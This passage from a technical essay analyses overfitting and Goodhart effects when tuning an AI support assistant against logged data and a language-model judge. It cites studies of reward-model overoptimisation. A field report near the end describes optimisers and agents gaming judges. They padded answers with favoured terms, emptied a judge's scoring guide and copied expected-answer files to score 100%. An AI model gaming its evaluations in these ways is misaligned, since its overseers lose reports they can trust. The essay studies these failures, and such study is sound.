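Suppose the judge has no systematic error, so G(θ) is zero for every setting. The measured score is then S(θ) = V(θ) + ε(θ), the true value plus luck. If the company picks a setting before looking at the log, the luck averages out to zero over many possible logs. But a search picks its winner for a high score, which luck helps to produce, so on average the winner scores above its true value. This overestimate is called *selection bias*.

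If the scores of single requests have a standard deviation of 0.4, an average over 400 requests has a standard error of 0.4/√400, or 0.02. Take several settings that are all equally good and whose errors are independent and follow a normal curve. The best of them then looks better than it is by these amounts:

| Settings compared | Average overestimate, in standard errors | Average overestimate of S |
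|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.065 |

Increasing the number of settings from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000, adds less than 0.02 to the figure in the last column, while a log four times as long would halve every figure in that column. Luck alone would spread the scores of ten such settings over a range of about 0.06. The ten scores in the worked round above covered a range of 0.08, so much of that ranking could have been luck.

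*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name in decision analysis and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. It shrinks as the true values move apart. For options one standard error apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54 standard errors, instead of the 0.22 they first reported, and a 73% chance of picking the best option. One standard error is 0.02 for the support company. With three settings 0.02 apart, it would pick a worse one about a quarter of the time and overestimate its choice by 0.011 on average.

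Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the simplest version, the true values of the candidate settings have mean m and standard deviation τ, and each score has standard error σ. Then

adjusted score = m + (S − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If τ and σ are both 0.02 and m is 0.74, a winning score of 0.78 shrinks to 0.76. When all the scores have the same σ, this shrinkage corrects the company's expectations but does not change the ranking. When σ differs between settings, it can change which one the company chooses. For example, a setting that scores 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04 falls to 0.752, below one that scores 0.78 with a standard error of 0.01, which falls to 0.772.

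The company needs values for m and τ. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, suggests hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates such quantities from the scores. The company should use only the scores from its first round of draws, because in later rounds the search draws settings near those that have already scored well.

### Luck that stays in the table

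In the Tetris experiments, every candidate played new games, so luck in one round did not carry over to the next. Replay removes this protection because the support company scores every setting on the same 400 requests. Each setting's ε(θ) is therefore fixed, and a setting that scores well by luck keeps the same advantage in every later round.

Suppose setting A has a true value of 0.74 and setting B a true value of 0.75, but on the stored log A scores 0.77 and B scores 0.75. A beats B in every round, so the search moves towards A. If the company could instead test both on 400 new requests per round, B would have the higher average over ten rounds about 87% of the time. On the stored log, extra rounds only help the search find the highest value of V + ε more exactly.

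The same is true of the judge's random errors. If the judge would score an answer 0.7 on average but happened to give it 0.9, the table keeps the 0.9 permanently. Scoring every outcome several times and storing the average reduces this error, but not the error that comes from which requests happened to be logged. If a quarter of the variance of single scores comes from the judge, averaging four scores per outcome lowers the standard error from 0.020 to only 0.018.

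Another option is to score each round on a different random subset of the log, say 200 of the 400 requests. If a setting owes its lead to a few requests, each of them will then be missing from about half the rounds. Researchers have tried something similar in hyperparameter tuning, which means choosing the options for training a machine-learning model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) describes a study by Lévesque that tuned one kind of model on 118 data sets. Changing the split between training and validation data for each evaluation improved the results on new data. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) mentions the same remedy but says that the field has no agreed solution.

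The benefit for a stored score table is probably smaller. In hyperparameter tuning, a new split also changes the model's training data. In the company's case, all the subsets come from the same 400 requests, so their average score over many rounds approaches the full-log score, including the part due to luck. The subsets also add noise to each round, which again makes erratic settings more likely to enter the elite set.

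### Can two thresholds overfit?

It is tempting to reply that a policy with two numbers cannot memorise 400 requests. There is some truth in this, and a standard inequality shows how much. For a single setting fixed in advance, and scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that

P(|S(θ) − E[S(θ)]| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

The *union bound* extends this to a whole list of settings: the chance that at least one score is off by t or more cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. With 80,601 settings and 400 requests, that sum is 80,601 × 2e^(−800t²). It equals 0.05 when

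t = √(ln(2 × 80,601 / 0.05) / 800) ≈ 0.137.

So with 95% probability, every one of the 80,601 scores lies within 0.137 of its expected value. Strictly, the company must write down the list of settings before it sees the log. Letting both thresholds run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.0025 gives a list of 80,601 settings. The company also has to count every setting the search could have tried, because a search with 20 rounds of 200 draws scores only 4,000 settings, but which 4,000 depends on the log.

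The same formula shows what few parameters buy:

| Policy | Distinct settings | Margin with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| One setting fixed in advance | 1 | 0.068 |
| Two thresholds | 80,601 | 0.137 |
| Six parameters with 20 values each | 64 million | 0.165 |
| A separate action for each of 400 kinds of request | 3⁴⁰⁰ | 0.74 |

A policy that can choose freely for each kind of request can fit almost anything, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. A policy with two thresholds is much safer, but its margin of 0.137 is still wider than the whole range of scores in the worked round. The company would need about 18,700 requests to reduce the margin to 0.02.

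The actual errors are likely to be much smaller than this margin, because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which half the scores are 0 and half are 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, a normal approximation reduces the margin for the same list to about 0.10.

The union bound also does not account for the correlation between the estimated scores of neighbouring settings. Under (0.30, 0.60) and (0.30, 0.65), the assistant treats about 380 of the 400 requests identically. Suppose that for the other 20, the difference between the scores for answering and asking has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between the two settings is then 0.5 × √20 / 400, or about 0.006. If the two estimates were independent, it would be 0.028.

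The resulting selection bias can be calculated for a simple case in which answering and asking are equally good on average at every level of confidence, so b has no effect on the true value. As b falls from 1 to 0, it crosses one request at a time, and each crossing moves the score up or down at random. The score therefore follows a random walk of 400 steps, and its maximum is on average about 0.5 × √(2 × 400/π) / 400, or 0.02, above its starting point. With both thresholds free and all three actions equally good, a similar calculation gives a little over 0.03. The 80,601 settings therefore produce about as much selection bias as a dozen independent ones. This bias is far below 0.137, but it is large enough to hide a real difference of 0.02 between two settings.

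None of this limits the judge's systematic error, because the inequality only keeps S(θ) close to its expected value, V(θ) + G(θ).

### A search that made the policy worse

Selection bias gets worse when the scores come from reweighting, because a few records with large importance weights can dominate the average. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, measured this effect in an artificial problem where they could calculate the true value of every policy. Each record ended in success or failure, so no judge's errors could mislead the search, and the reweighted estimate was unbiased.

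Each case had ten numerical features, and the policy chose one of ten actions. A parameter β₀ controlled how strongly the logging policy favoured actions with a high chance of success. New policies had the same form but used chances of success predicted by models that Saito and Nomura trained on 1,000 records. They scored 1,000 trial settings on another 1,000 records, the validation set. A setting had at most five parts: the type of prediction model, two or three options for training it, and how strongly the policy favoured actions with a high predicted chance of success.

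The search started from the logging policy and used TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator), which models where good scores have occurred and concentrates later trials there. The results are averages over 25 runs, and the values of the logging policies come from an appendix to *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*.

| β₀ | Logging policy | Its true value | True value of the chosen policy |
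|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uniformly random | 0.501 | Much higher |
| 3 | Somewhat better than random | 0.580 | Little changed |
| 20 | Nearly optimal | 0.719 | Significantly lower |

In all three cases the validation score rose steadily during the search. With β₀ = 20, a company watching only that score would have replaced a nearly optimal policy with a worse one and believed it had made a large improvement.

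Saito and Nomura then repeated the experiment with random search. For β₀ = 0 and 3, it found policies about as good as those from TPE. For β₀ = 20, it found better ones, although TPE raised the validation score more. The results were similar with a doubly robust estimate.

The formula for the logging policy shows why β₀ = 20 was so harmful. If one action's chance of success is 0.2 lower than another's, the logging policy takes it only e^(−20 × 0.2), or about one fifty-fifth, as often. If a new policy always takes the worse action, each record of that action gets a weight of more than 55. A single lucky success then adds at least 0.055 to an average over 1,000 records. Few trial settings benefit from such luck, but a search for high scores will find the ones that do.

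Two propositions describe the problem more generally. Write θ* for the setting with the highest true value and θ̂ for the one with the highest score. If the scores are unbiased, then

E[S(θ̂)] ≥ V(θ*) ≥ E[V(θ̂)].

On average, the score of the winner, θ̂, is at least as high as the true value of the best possible setting, θ*. This is because θ̂ scores at least as well as θ* in any log, and the score of θ* is right on average because θ* does not depend on the log. The true value of θ̂ is no higher than that of θ*, since no setting has a higher true value than θ*.

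The second proposition splits up the loss from choosing the wrong setting. Now let θ̂ be whatever setting the search returns, and let S_max be the highest score that any setting could get. When the scores have no systematic error,

V(θ*) − V(θ̂) = [S_max − S(θ̂)] + [ε(θ̂) − ε(θ*)] + [S(θ*) − S_max].

The last bracket is the same for every search method. A stronger optimiser makes S_max − S(θ̂) smaller, but it can increase ε(θ̂) by a larger amount. Suppose the best setting has a true value of 0.80 and a score of 0.79, while the highest-scoring setting has a true value of 0.74 and a score of 0.86. A strong search returns the highest-scoring setting, for a loss of 0 + 0.13 − 0.07 = 0.06. A weaker search might stop at a setting with a true value of 0.78 and a score of 0.83, for a loss of 0.03 + 0.06 − 0.07 = 0.02. Saito and Nomura found this pattern in their trials, where TPE sampled settings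 with badly overestimated values more often than random search did.

They did not test the cross-entropy method, but they say their argument applies to other optimisers, including CMA-ES, which is closely related. Cross-entropy search also concentrates its draws where scores are high. The support company's case differs from theirs more in the data than in the search method. Its table is complete, so it doesn't need weights, and one lucky request can raise a score by at most 0.0025. The risk of overfitting is much greater for a company that reweights a log from a nearly deterministic policy.

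### Penalising uncertainty and staying near the old policy

Saito and Nomura propose two corrections. One is to search for the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest score:

cautious score = S(θ) − t × (standard error of S(θ)),

where t comes from Student's t-distribution, by default for 90% confidence. A setting that owes its score to a few heavy weights has a large standard error and loses its advantage. They chose the t-distribution because Hoeffding's inequality was far too cautious. In their simulations, lower limits from Hoeffding's inequality never failed, although the confidence level allowed them to fail 5% of the time. The limits from the t-distribution failed at about the intended rate.

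The other correction mixes each trial policy with the logging policy, so that the logging policy makes a share α of the decisions. After each trial, a significance test compares the two policies and gives a score of +1 if the logging policy is clearly better, −1 if it is clearly worse and 0 if the result is unclear. The average of these scores raises or lowers α during the search. If the logging policy were clearly better in every comparison, α would end at 1 and the search would return the logging policy unchanged.

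With β₀ = 20, the corrected search no longer ended significantly below the logging policy. With β₀ = 3, its results were more stable, and with β₀ = 0, it still found a much better policy but took longer. Most of the benefit came from the mixing, which improved the final true value by 23.6% when added at β₀ = 20, compared with 1.6% for adding the cautious score.

The evidence from real data is limited. On 100,000 records from an online fashion shop, the corrected search raised the click rate from 0.5199% to 0.5214%, an average over five runs reported without a margin of error.

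*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also keeps the new policy near the randomised one that collected the data. Its method trades off the policy's estimated value against its expected z-score (the estimated gain divided by its standard error) in a later significance test. The chosen policy may have a smaller estimated gain, but the company has a better chance of confirming that gain in the test.

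### Choosing the estimator before the search

A company that reweights must also choose among inverse-propensity, doubly robust and model-based estimates, often with a limit on large weights. Trying them all and keeping the one with the largest estimated improvement would add more selection bias.

Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, offer a better way to choose. Their method takes one fixed policy and asks which estimator measures its value most accurately:

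1. Split the log at random into two parts.
2. Apply a candidate estimator to one part and an unbiased estimator, the *validator*, to the other.
3. Record the squared difference between the two results.
4. Repeat for several random splits, ten in the main experiments.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest average difference after adding one standard error.

Adding the standard error guards against selection bias among the estimators, since one of many poor candidates could otherwise match the validator by luck. Cief and colleagues also make the sizes of the two parts proportional to the variances of the two estimators. If the validator's variance is three times the candidate's, the validator gets 300 of 400 records. Both changes greatly improved on ordinary cross-validation with a 90/10 split, but with the new split in place, adding the standard error made no further difference.

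On nine public data sets, the method avoided the worst of three estimators and did better on average than two earlier selection methods. It also tuned the options of seven other estimators across 90 combinations of data set, logging policy and new policy. Where formulas from theory existed, they generally did best, and the method often matched them.

The validator must be unbiased. When Cief and colleagues used a prediction model as the validator, the method chose that same model as the best estimator, even though the model performed badly. Agreement between two estimates is weak evidence of accuracy if both contain the same error.

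Cief and colleagues stress that choosing a policy is a different problem from choosing an estimator. Their candidate estimators all estimate the same number, whereas each setting in a search has its own true value. The support company could use their method to pick an estimator for one or two typical settings and keep it throughout the search, but it may not be as accurate for the settings the search finds.

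### When a model fills in the missing scores

The errors in S discussed so far come from luck, and independent data would expose them. Errors in a predictor or simulator can behave differently. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two used a model to fill in the missing outcomes and then evaluated the policy on those outcomes.

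A common defence is to split the data and train one model for choosing the policy and another for evaluating it. This works if the models' errors are pure noise, but not if both models are wrong in the same way. Suppose answers to low-confidence requests truly score 0.3, but the log contains few of them. Many models pull their predictions towards a default value where data are scarce, so a model might predict 0.6. The search then lowers b because the inflated predictions make doing so look better. A second model, trained on the other half of the log, makes the same mistake and wrongly confirms the gain.

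Bastani and colleagues tested this in a simulation of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the data so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still estimated a gain in employment of around 60%, and the estimate was stable when they repeated the analysis on resampled data. Published estimates of the gain for real refugee programmes range from 22% to 75%. The simulation does not show that those gains are false, and after seeing the criticism, one of the research groups produced evidence of real gains without relying on a model.

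Splitting also leaves less data for each step. The most effective version needs separate data for training the first model, choosing the policy, training the second model and evaluating the policy, so the support company would have 100 requests for each. If a model is too simple to represent how customers behave, a longer log won't remove its error.

Models can still be useful for ranking a short list. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared ways to choose among candidate policies that share one log. On data with exactly known values, a prediction model picked the best candidate more often than reweighting did. Reweighting did better on data from randomised trials, but the reference answer there was itself a weighted estimate, which favours reweighting. A model's errors can also do less harm in a choice from a fixed list than in a search, which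 can exploit them.

### How often tuning goes wrong

The largest body of evidence on how often overfitting leads to a worse choice comes from hyperparameter tuning, although it involves no replay and no judge. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both the validation score used to choose settings and a test score on separate data. They measured *overtuning*, the amount by which the final choice did worse on the test than a setting that had led on validation earlier in the same run. A validation score can be far too high without any overtuning, as long as the right setting is still chosen.

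Among runs in which tuning could noticeably improve results, about 60% had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried or the default. One collection had almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half of the runs had some, and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

Other studies disagree about how much a stronger search adds to the risk. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis that found little evidence of substantial overfitting in Kaggle competitions, where entrants repeatedly test their models on the same public data. They also describe a 2025 comparison by Schröder and colleagues on 64 data sets, in which Bayesian optimisation produced a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search did, but made slightly better final choices. Larger validation sets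 reduced the part of the gap that comes from selecting the best-scoring candidate, but the part that comes from the search adapting to the scores could persist. Saito and Nomura's failure at β₀ = 20, where the starting policy was already close to the best and the weights were very uneven, is therefore not typical of tuning in general.

Even so, there is little to gain from searching for the last few thousandths of a score. In Lévesque's study, choosing the final configuration by a statistical model's smoothed prediction instead of the best single score improved the results further. For a cross-entropy search, the closest equivalent is to return the mean of the last distribution. Makarova and colleagues, whom Schneider and colleagues also cite, used the variance of the validation score to decide when to stop Bayesian optimisation early, and found that stopping early reduced accuracy only slightly.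 The support company could similarly stop once a round improves the elite cutoff by less than about 0.006, the standard error of the difference between neighbouring settings in the example above.

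## Overfitting the judge

A longer log reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently overrates one kind of outcome. Suppose that on the quarter of the support company's requests with confidence between 0.45 and 0.70, the assistant's immediate answers read well but often miss what the customer meant, and the judge doesn't detect these errors.

| What the assistant does | True worth | Judge's score |
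|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Asks a clarifying question | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the old setting, (0.4, 0.7), the assistant asks a question in all of these cases. Lowering b to 0.45 makes it answer instead. The measured score rises by 0.25 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 0.0125, but the true value falls by 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.075. In the earlier split of S(θ), the systematic judge error G rises by 0.0875, which more than offsets the loss in true value.

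More episodes make the search more likely to choose the worse setting. Suppose the difference between the two scores for a single request has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then the chances are:

| Requests in the log | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the worse setting scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.040 | 62% |
| 400 | 0.0125 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 0.006 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | Over 99.9% |

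With a small log, luck sometimes protects the company from its judge. With a large one, it almost never does.

The company could easily miss this error when it checks the judge. If the judge is right about everything else, its average error over the 1,200 entries in the table is 100 × 0.35 / 1,200, or 0.029. Over the 400 logged outcomes, the average error is zero, because the old setting never answered these requests at once.

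### What few parameters prevent

The assistant had already written the misleading answers when the company filled in its table, and the thresholds only determine how many of them count. A search over two thresholds can shift the mix of answers, questions and handovers, but it cannot add an apology or a keyword to an answer. An optimiser that could rewrite the assistant's prompt might try thousands of phrasings and keep the ones the judge overrates most.

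This limits the damage in a way the company can calculate. Leave luck aside, and let θ̂ and θ* again be the highest-scoring setting and the truly best one. Since S(θ̂) is at least S(θ*), and S is now V + G,

V(θ*) − V(θ̂) ≤ G(θ̂) − G(θ*).

The loss can't exceed the difference in judge error between the two settings. Suppose people have labelled outcomes for each action in each confidence band, and the judge's average error is between −0.02 and 0.05 for every combination of action and band. If the thresholds sit on the edges of the bands, G is also in that range for every setting, so the loss is at most 0.07. An optimiser that rewrites prompts would produce new, unlabelled outcomes, so the old labels would no longer bound the loss.

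Tuning against an imperfect measure can cause a large loss even when there is only one parameter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a simulated recommender whose only parameter was how far it adjusted its recommendations after each piece of feedback. The user's stated preferences drifted towards whatever the recommender had already shown. The measure used to score the settings underestimated this drift but was otherwise correct, and its correlation with the true goal was 0.8 over 100,000 random settings. The setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539.

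The satisfaction formula exaggerates the effect because it gives up to 100,000 points for a perfect match in a single round and far fewer for a near miss, whereas the support company's scores run from 0 to 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive, not compelling. The error was also in the simulated user's reactions, so in offline tuning it would be a replay error, which adds to G in the same way.

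### Regression towards the average

Judge errors make a measured gain misleading even if they have nothing to do with how good a setting is. Suppose the true values of the candidate settings vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the judge's systematic errors vary independently of them with a standard deviation of 0.03. A setting that scores far above average probably owes some of its lead to each. If both follow normal curves, Smith and Winkler's correction for luck applies to judge error too:

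expected true gain = measured gain × 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.03²) = measured gain × 4/13,

with both gains counted from the average candidate. A measured gain of 0.06 therefore implies an expected true gain of about 0.018. The other 0.042 is judge error. The true gain is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.017, so there is a 13% chance that the setting is worse than average.

Sampling noise reduces the expected true gain further. With 400 requests, it adds a standard error of 0.02, which lowers the expected gain to 0.06 × 4/17, or 0.014. Even an unlimited log would raise it only to 0.018.

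Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that, if errors are independent in this way, the expected true value always rises with the measured score. The winner would perform worse than the company expected, but it would still be the best choice.

In the opening example, however, the true value fell as the measured score rose. This happened because the errors were not independent: answering more of the doubtful requests increased the judge's error and reduced the true value at the same time. If r is the correlation between V and G across settings, the multiplier in the formula becomes

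(0.02² + 0.0006r) / (0.02² + 0.03² + 0.0012r).

The expected true gain is negative when r is below −2/3. At r = −0.8, a measured gain of 0.06 implies an expected true loss of 0.014. In general, r must be below −SD(V)/SD(G), where SD is the standard deviation. This is possible only if judge errors vary more between settings than true values do, which is most likely late in a search, when the remaining settings are all about equally good.

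### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists call this problem *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its measure. Each could affect the support company:

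- *Regressional*: choosing a high score also selects for error, as in the calculation with 4/13.
- *Extremal*: optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The judge scores answers correctly above a confidence of 0.70, so nothing in the log hints at its error of 0.35 just below.
- *Causal*: acting on the measure breaks the link. In the log, short conversations may usually mean solved problems, so the judge rewards them. Lowering b makes more conversations short without solving more problems.
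- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals causes the breakdown. Customers might learn which phrases make the assistant confident enough to grant a refund.

The distinction matters most for the first two kinds, regressional and extremal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, compares them to interpolation and extrapolation. Bayesian shrinkage handles the regressional kind fairly well. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation leaves the range of typical cases. In the company's example, any estimate of the judge's error from logged answers would be an extrapolation.

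### When a few errors are very large

The regression argument assumed normal errors, which are rarely far from their average. Suppose instead that the judge is exactly right about 9,990 of 10,000 settings and overrates the other ten by 0.20. The true values again follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the ten overrated settings are, on average, no better or worse than the rest.

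| Settings kept, by measured score | Their average true gain |
|---|---|
| Best 1,000 | 0.035 |
| Best 100 | 0.049 |
| Best 10 | 0 |

Keeping fewer of the top-scoring settings helps at first. But the ten with the highest scores are exactly the ten that the judge overrates, and on average they are no better than settings drawn at random. If they also lie close together, as settings with a shared error probably would, a cross-entropy search will refit its distribution around them.

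El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how this depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They assume that the error is independent of the goal and keep an ever smaller top fraction of candidates. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the average goal keeps rising, although the correlation between goal and measure among the remaining candidates slowly approaches zero. When the goal is limited to the range from 0 to 1 and the errors are exponential, the average goal levels off, so further selection doesn't help. They call this a *weak* Goodhart's law. If the errors instead follow a power law, which makes very large errors much more common, the average goal rises and then falls back to where it would have been without selection. They call this a *strong* Goodhart's law.

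A short calculation explains the fall. Let m be a high cutoff for the measured score, g a candidate's goal, and β the exponent of the power law. Among candidates with goal g that pass the cutoff, the average measured score is

m + (m − g) / (β − 2).

A poor candidate, with a low g, needs a larger error to reach the cutoff. If errors follow a power law, a candidate that needs a larger error tends to exceed the cutoff by more when it does reach it. Poor candidates therefore take a disproportionate share of the top places.

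El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection when the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law. If the goal and the measure have a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can do harm. Keeping the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Five ideal rounds of cross-entropy search with an elite fraction of 0.1 would keep the top 0.001%. But the limit depends heavily on the assumptions: in an example where the goal also had a heavy tail, harm began only when selection reached about one candidate in four million.

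The support company's judge cannot make unlimited errors, because its scale stops at 1. Limited errors can still produce the pattern in the table above, where none exceeds 0.20. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for extreme errors in reward models, which score text by how much people are likely to prefer it. Their results were consistent with light-tailed errors, which is somewhat reassuring. But they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, and a policy could then earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the model it started from.

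Selection can do more harm when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet selection drives the goal down without limit because the error's tail is thickest where the goal is lowest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and shows that the form of the dependence matters as well as the tail. In one of its examples, maximising the measure minimises the goal, and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Even if the errors look moderate, a company therefore also needs to know which settings they favour.

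### How learned evaluators fail under optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores *gold*. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against the small models and checked the results with the gold model.

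They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Both methods first raised the gold score and then lowered it, while the small model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler distance between the optimised and original answers. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score was close to

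R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was close to d(α − β ln d), with different values of α and β for each method. Gao and colleagues had fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it also predicted results up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. However, d grows slowly with n. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, the gain under this formula would not return to zero until the best of about five million.

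The decline shows that regression was not the only problem, unless the errors had unusual distributions. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure. For example, an evaluator may correctly score longer answers higher within the range it was trained on, and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more training comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

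Scaling laws of this kind also apply without a separate evaluator. Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' second formula fitted these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

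Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. In their model, the true worth of each answer is a draw from a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even perfect use of them can't be expected to beat the best of 2M draws. The amount of optimisation sets a similar limit. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

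√min(ln M, K),

where K is the Kullback-Leibler distance that the optimiser may travel from the original model.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew about as slowly as the formula predicts, with √(ln M) rising by only about 40% for 500 times as much data. The exact shape is less certain, because a curve in ln M fitted almost as well as one in √(ln M), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

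The comparisons in this research are training data for the judge, whereas the support company uses its 400 requests to test its settings. More labels can improve the judge, though slowly, but more requests don't change it.

These experiments give a language model far more freedom than two thresholds give the support assistant. Best-of-n can pick a different response that the reward model overrates for every prompt, while a threshold applies the same rule to every request. But the experiments also understate one risk, since Gao and colleagues note that they measured the gap between two reward models, and that the gap between people's labels and what people really want would add to it.

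### A field report on language-model judges

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes optimisers working against language-model judges in commercial use. Over several months, a language model repeatedly rewrote the prompts of agents that reviewed contracts and checked legal compliance, and the system kept changes that raised the agents' scores. A related loop rewrote the prompt of a code-quality judge to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The ten test sets had 9 to 100 cases each.

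In the clearest case of exploitation, a judge compared an agent's explanation of a legal problem with a human reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding problems.

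In an early version of the code-rating loop, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could not read the judge's resulting output, so it silently entered a rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the placeholder prompt as the best candidate.

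A third failure came from the reference labels. The software that imported reviewers' decisions looked for a particular string and recorded "no violation" whenever the string was missing. The agent correctly flagged one agreement for lacking required tax clauses, but the label marked the agreement as compliant. The optimiser therefore treated the warning as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

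Some agents also found files with the expected answers and copied them, scoring 100% on a set of 47 contracts. A test case that agents could pass only by copying exposed this. After Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them, the score was 68.1%. Gao and colleagues had thought their 2022 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, but that more capable models might be able to.

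Wahi tried to repair the code judge by changing its prompt over six rounds, testing each version on 54 code directories. Exact agreement is the share of ratings that matched the reference.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
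| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped. It left the scoring guide alone and made the judge write its reasons before choosing a score. Wahi concludes that restricting how a judge produces its verdict works better than telling it what to value. The evidence for this is weak. The 9.3-point gain over round 5 is only five more directories out of 54, and the 5.6-point gain over the original is only three. Wahi ran each version once, and a model calibrated on human ratings supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

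The wider report has similar weaknesses. It has a single author, most of its test sets contain fewer than 20 cases, and all the systems used the same family of models. Some details also conflict. Tuning the judge on a small subset produced 80% agreement on that subset and 51.9% on the full set, but the report gives the subset's size as 15 directories in one place and 10 in another. According to a table, an automatic check rejected the empty prompt, but according to the text, only a human audit caught it. The report is good evidence that such failures occur, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

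Wahi's optimiser rewrote prompts, so only some of these failures carry over to thresholds. A threshold search could not write the preamble, empty the scoring guide or read the answer files, but it could follow corrupted labels. If the company's software recorded many successful handovers as failures, the search would lower a and pass fewer requests to staff. Default scores could also mislead the search. Suppose the software enters 0.5 whenever it cannot read the judge's reply, which happens mostly with long, confused answers worth 0.2. Settings that produce more of those answers would then score too well.

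### Planners that search a learned model

A *planner* chooses actions by simulating their consequences, and many planners use the cross-entropy method. If the simulator is a learned model that also predicts rewards, its errors can mislead the search just as a judge's errors can. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) studies such a planner on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land softly on a pad.

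The model was trained on 872 games played by people. At each step of a new game, the planner drew 384 sequences of 25 actions, kept the best 48 according to the model, and refitted its probabilities with a smoothing weight of 0.7. After four rounds it carried out the first action of the best sequence, then started again.

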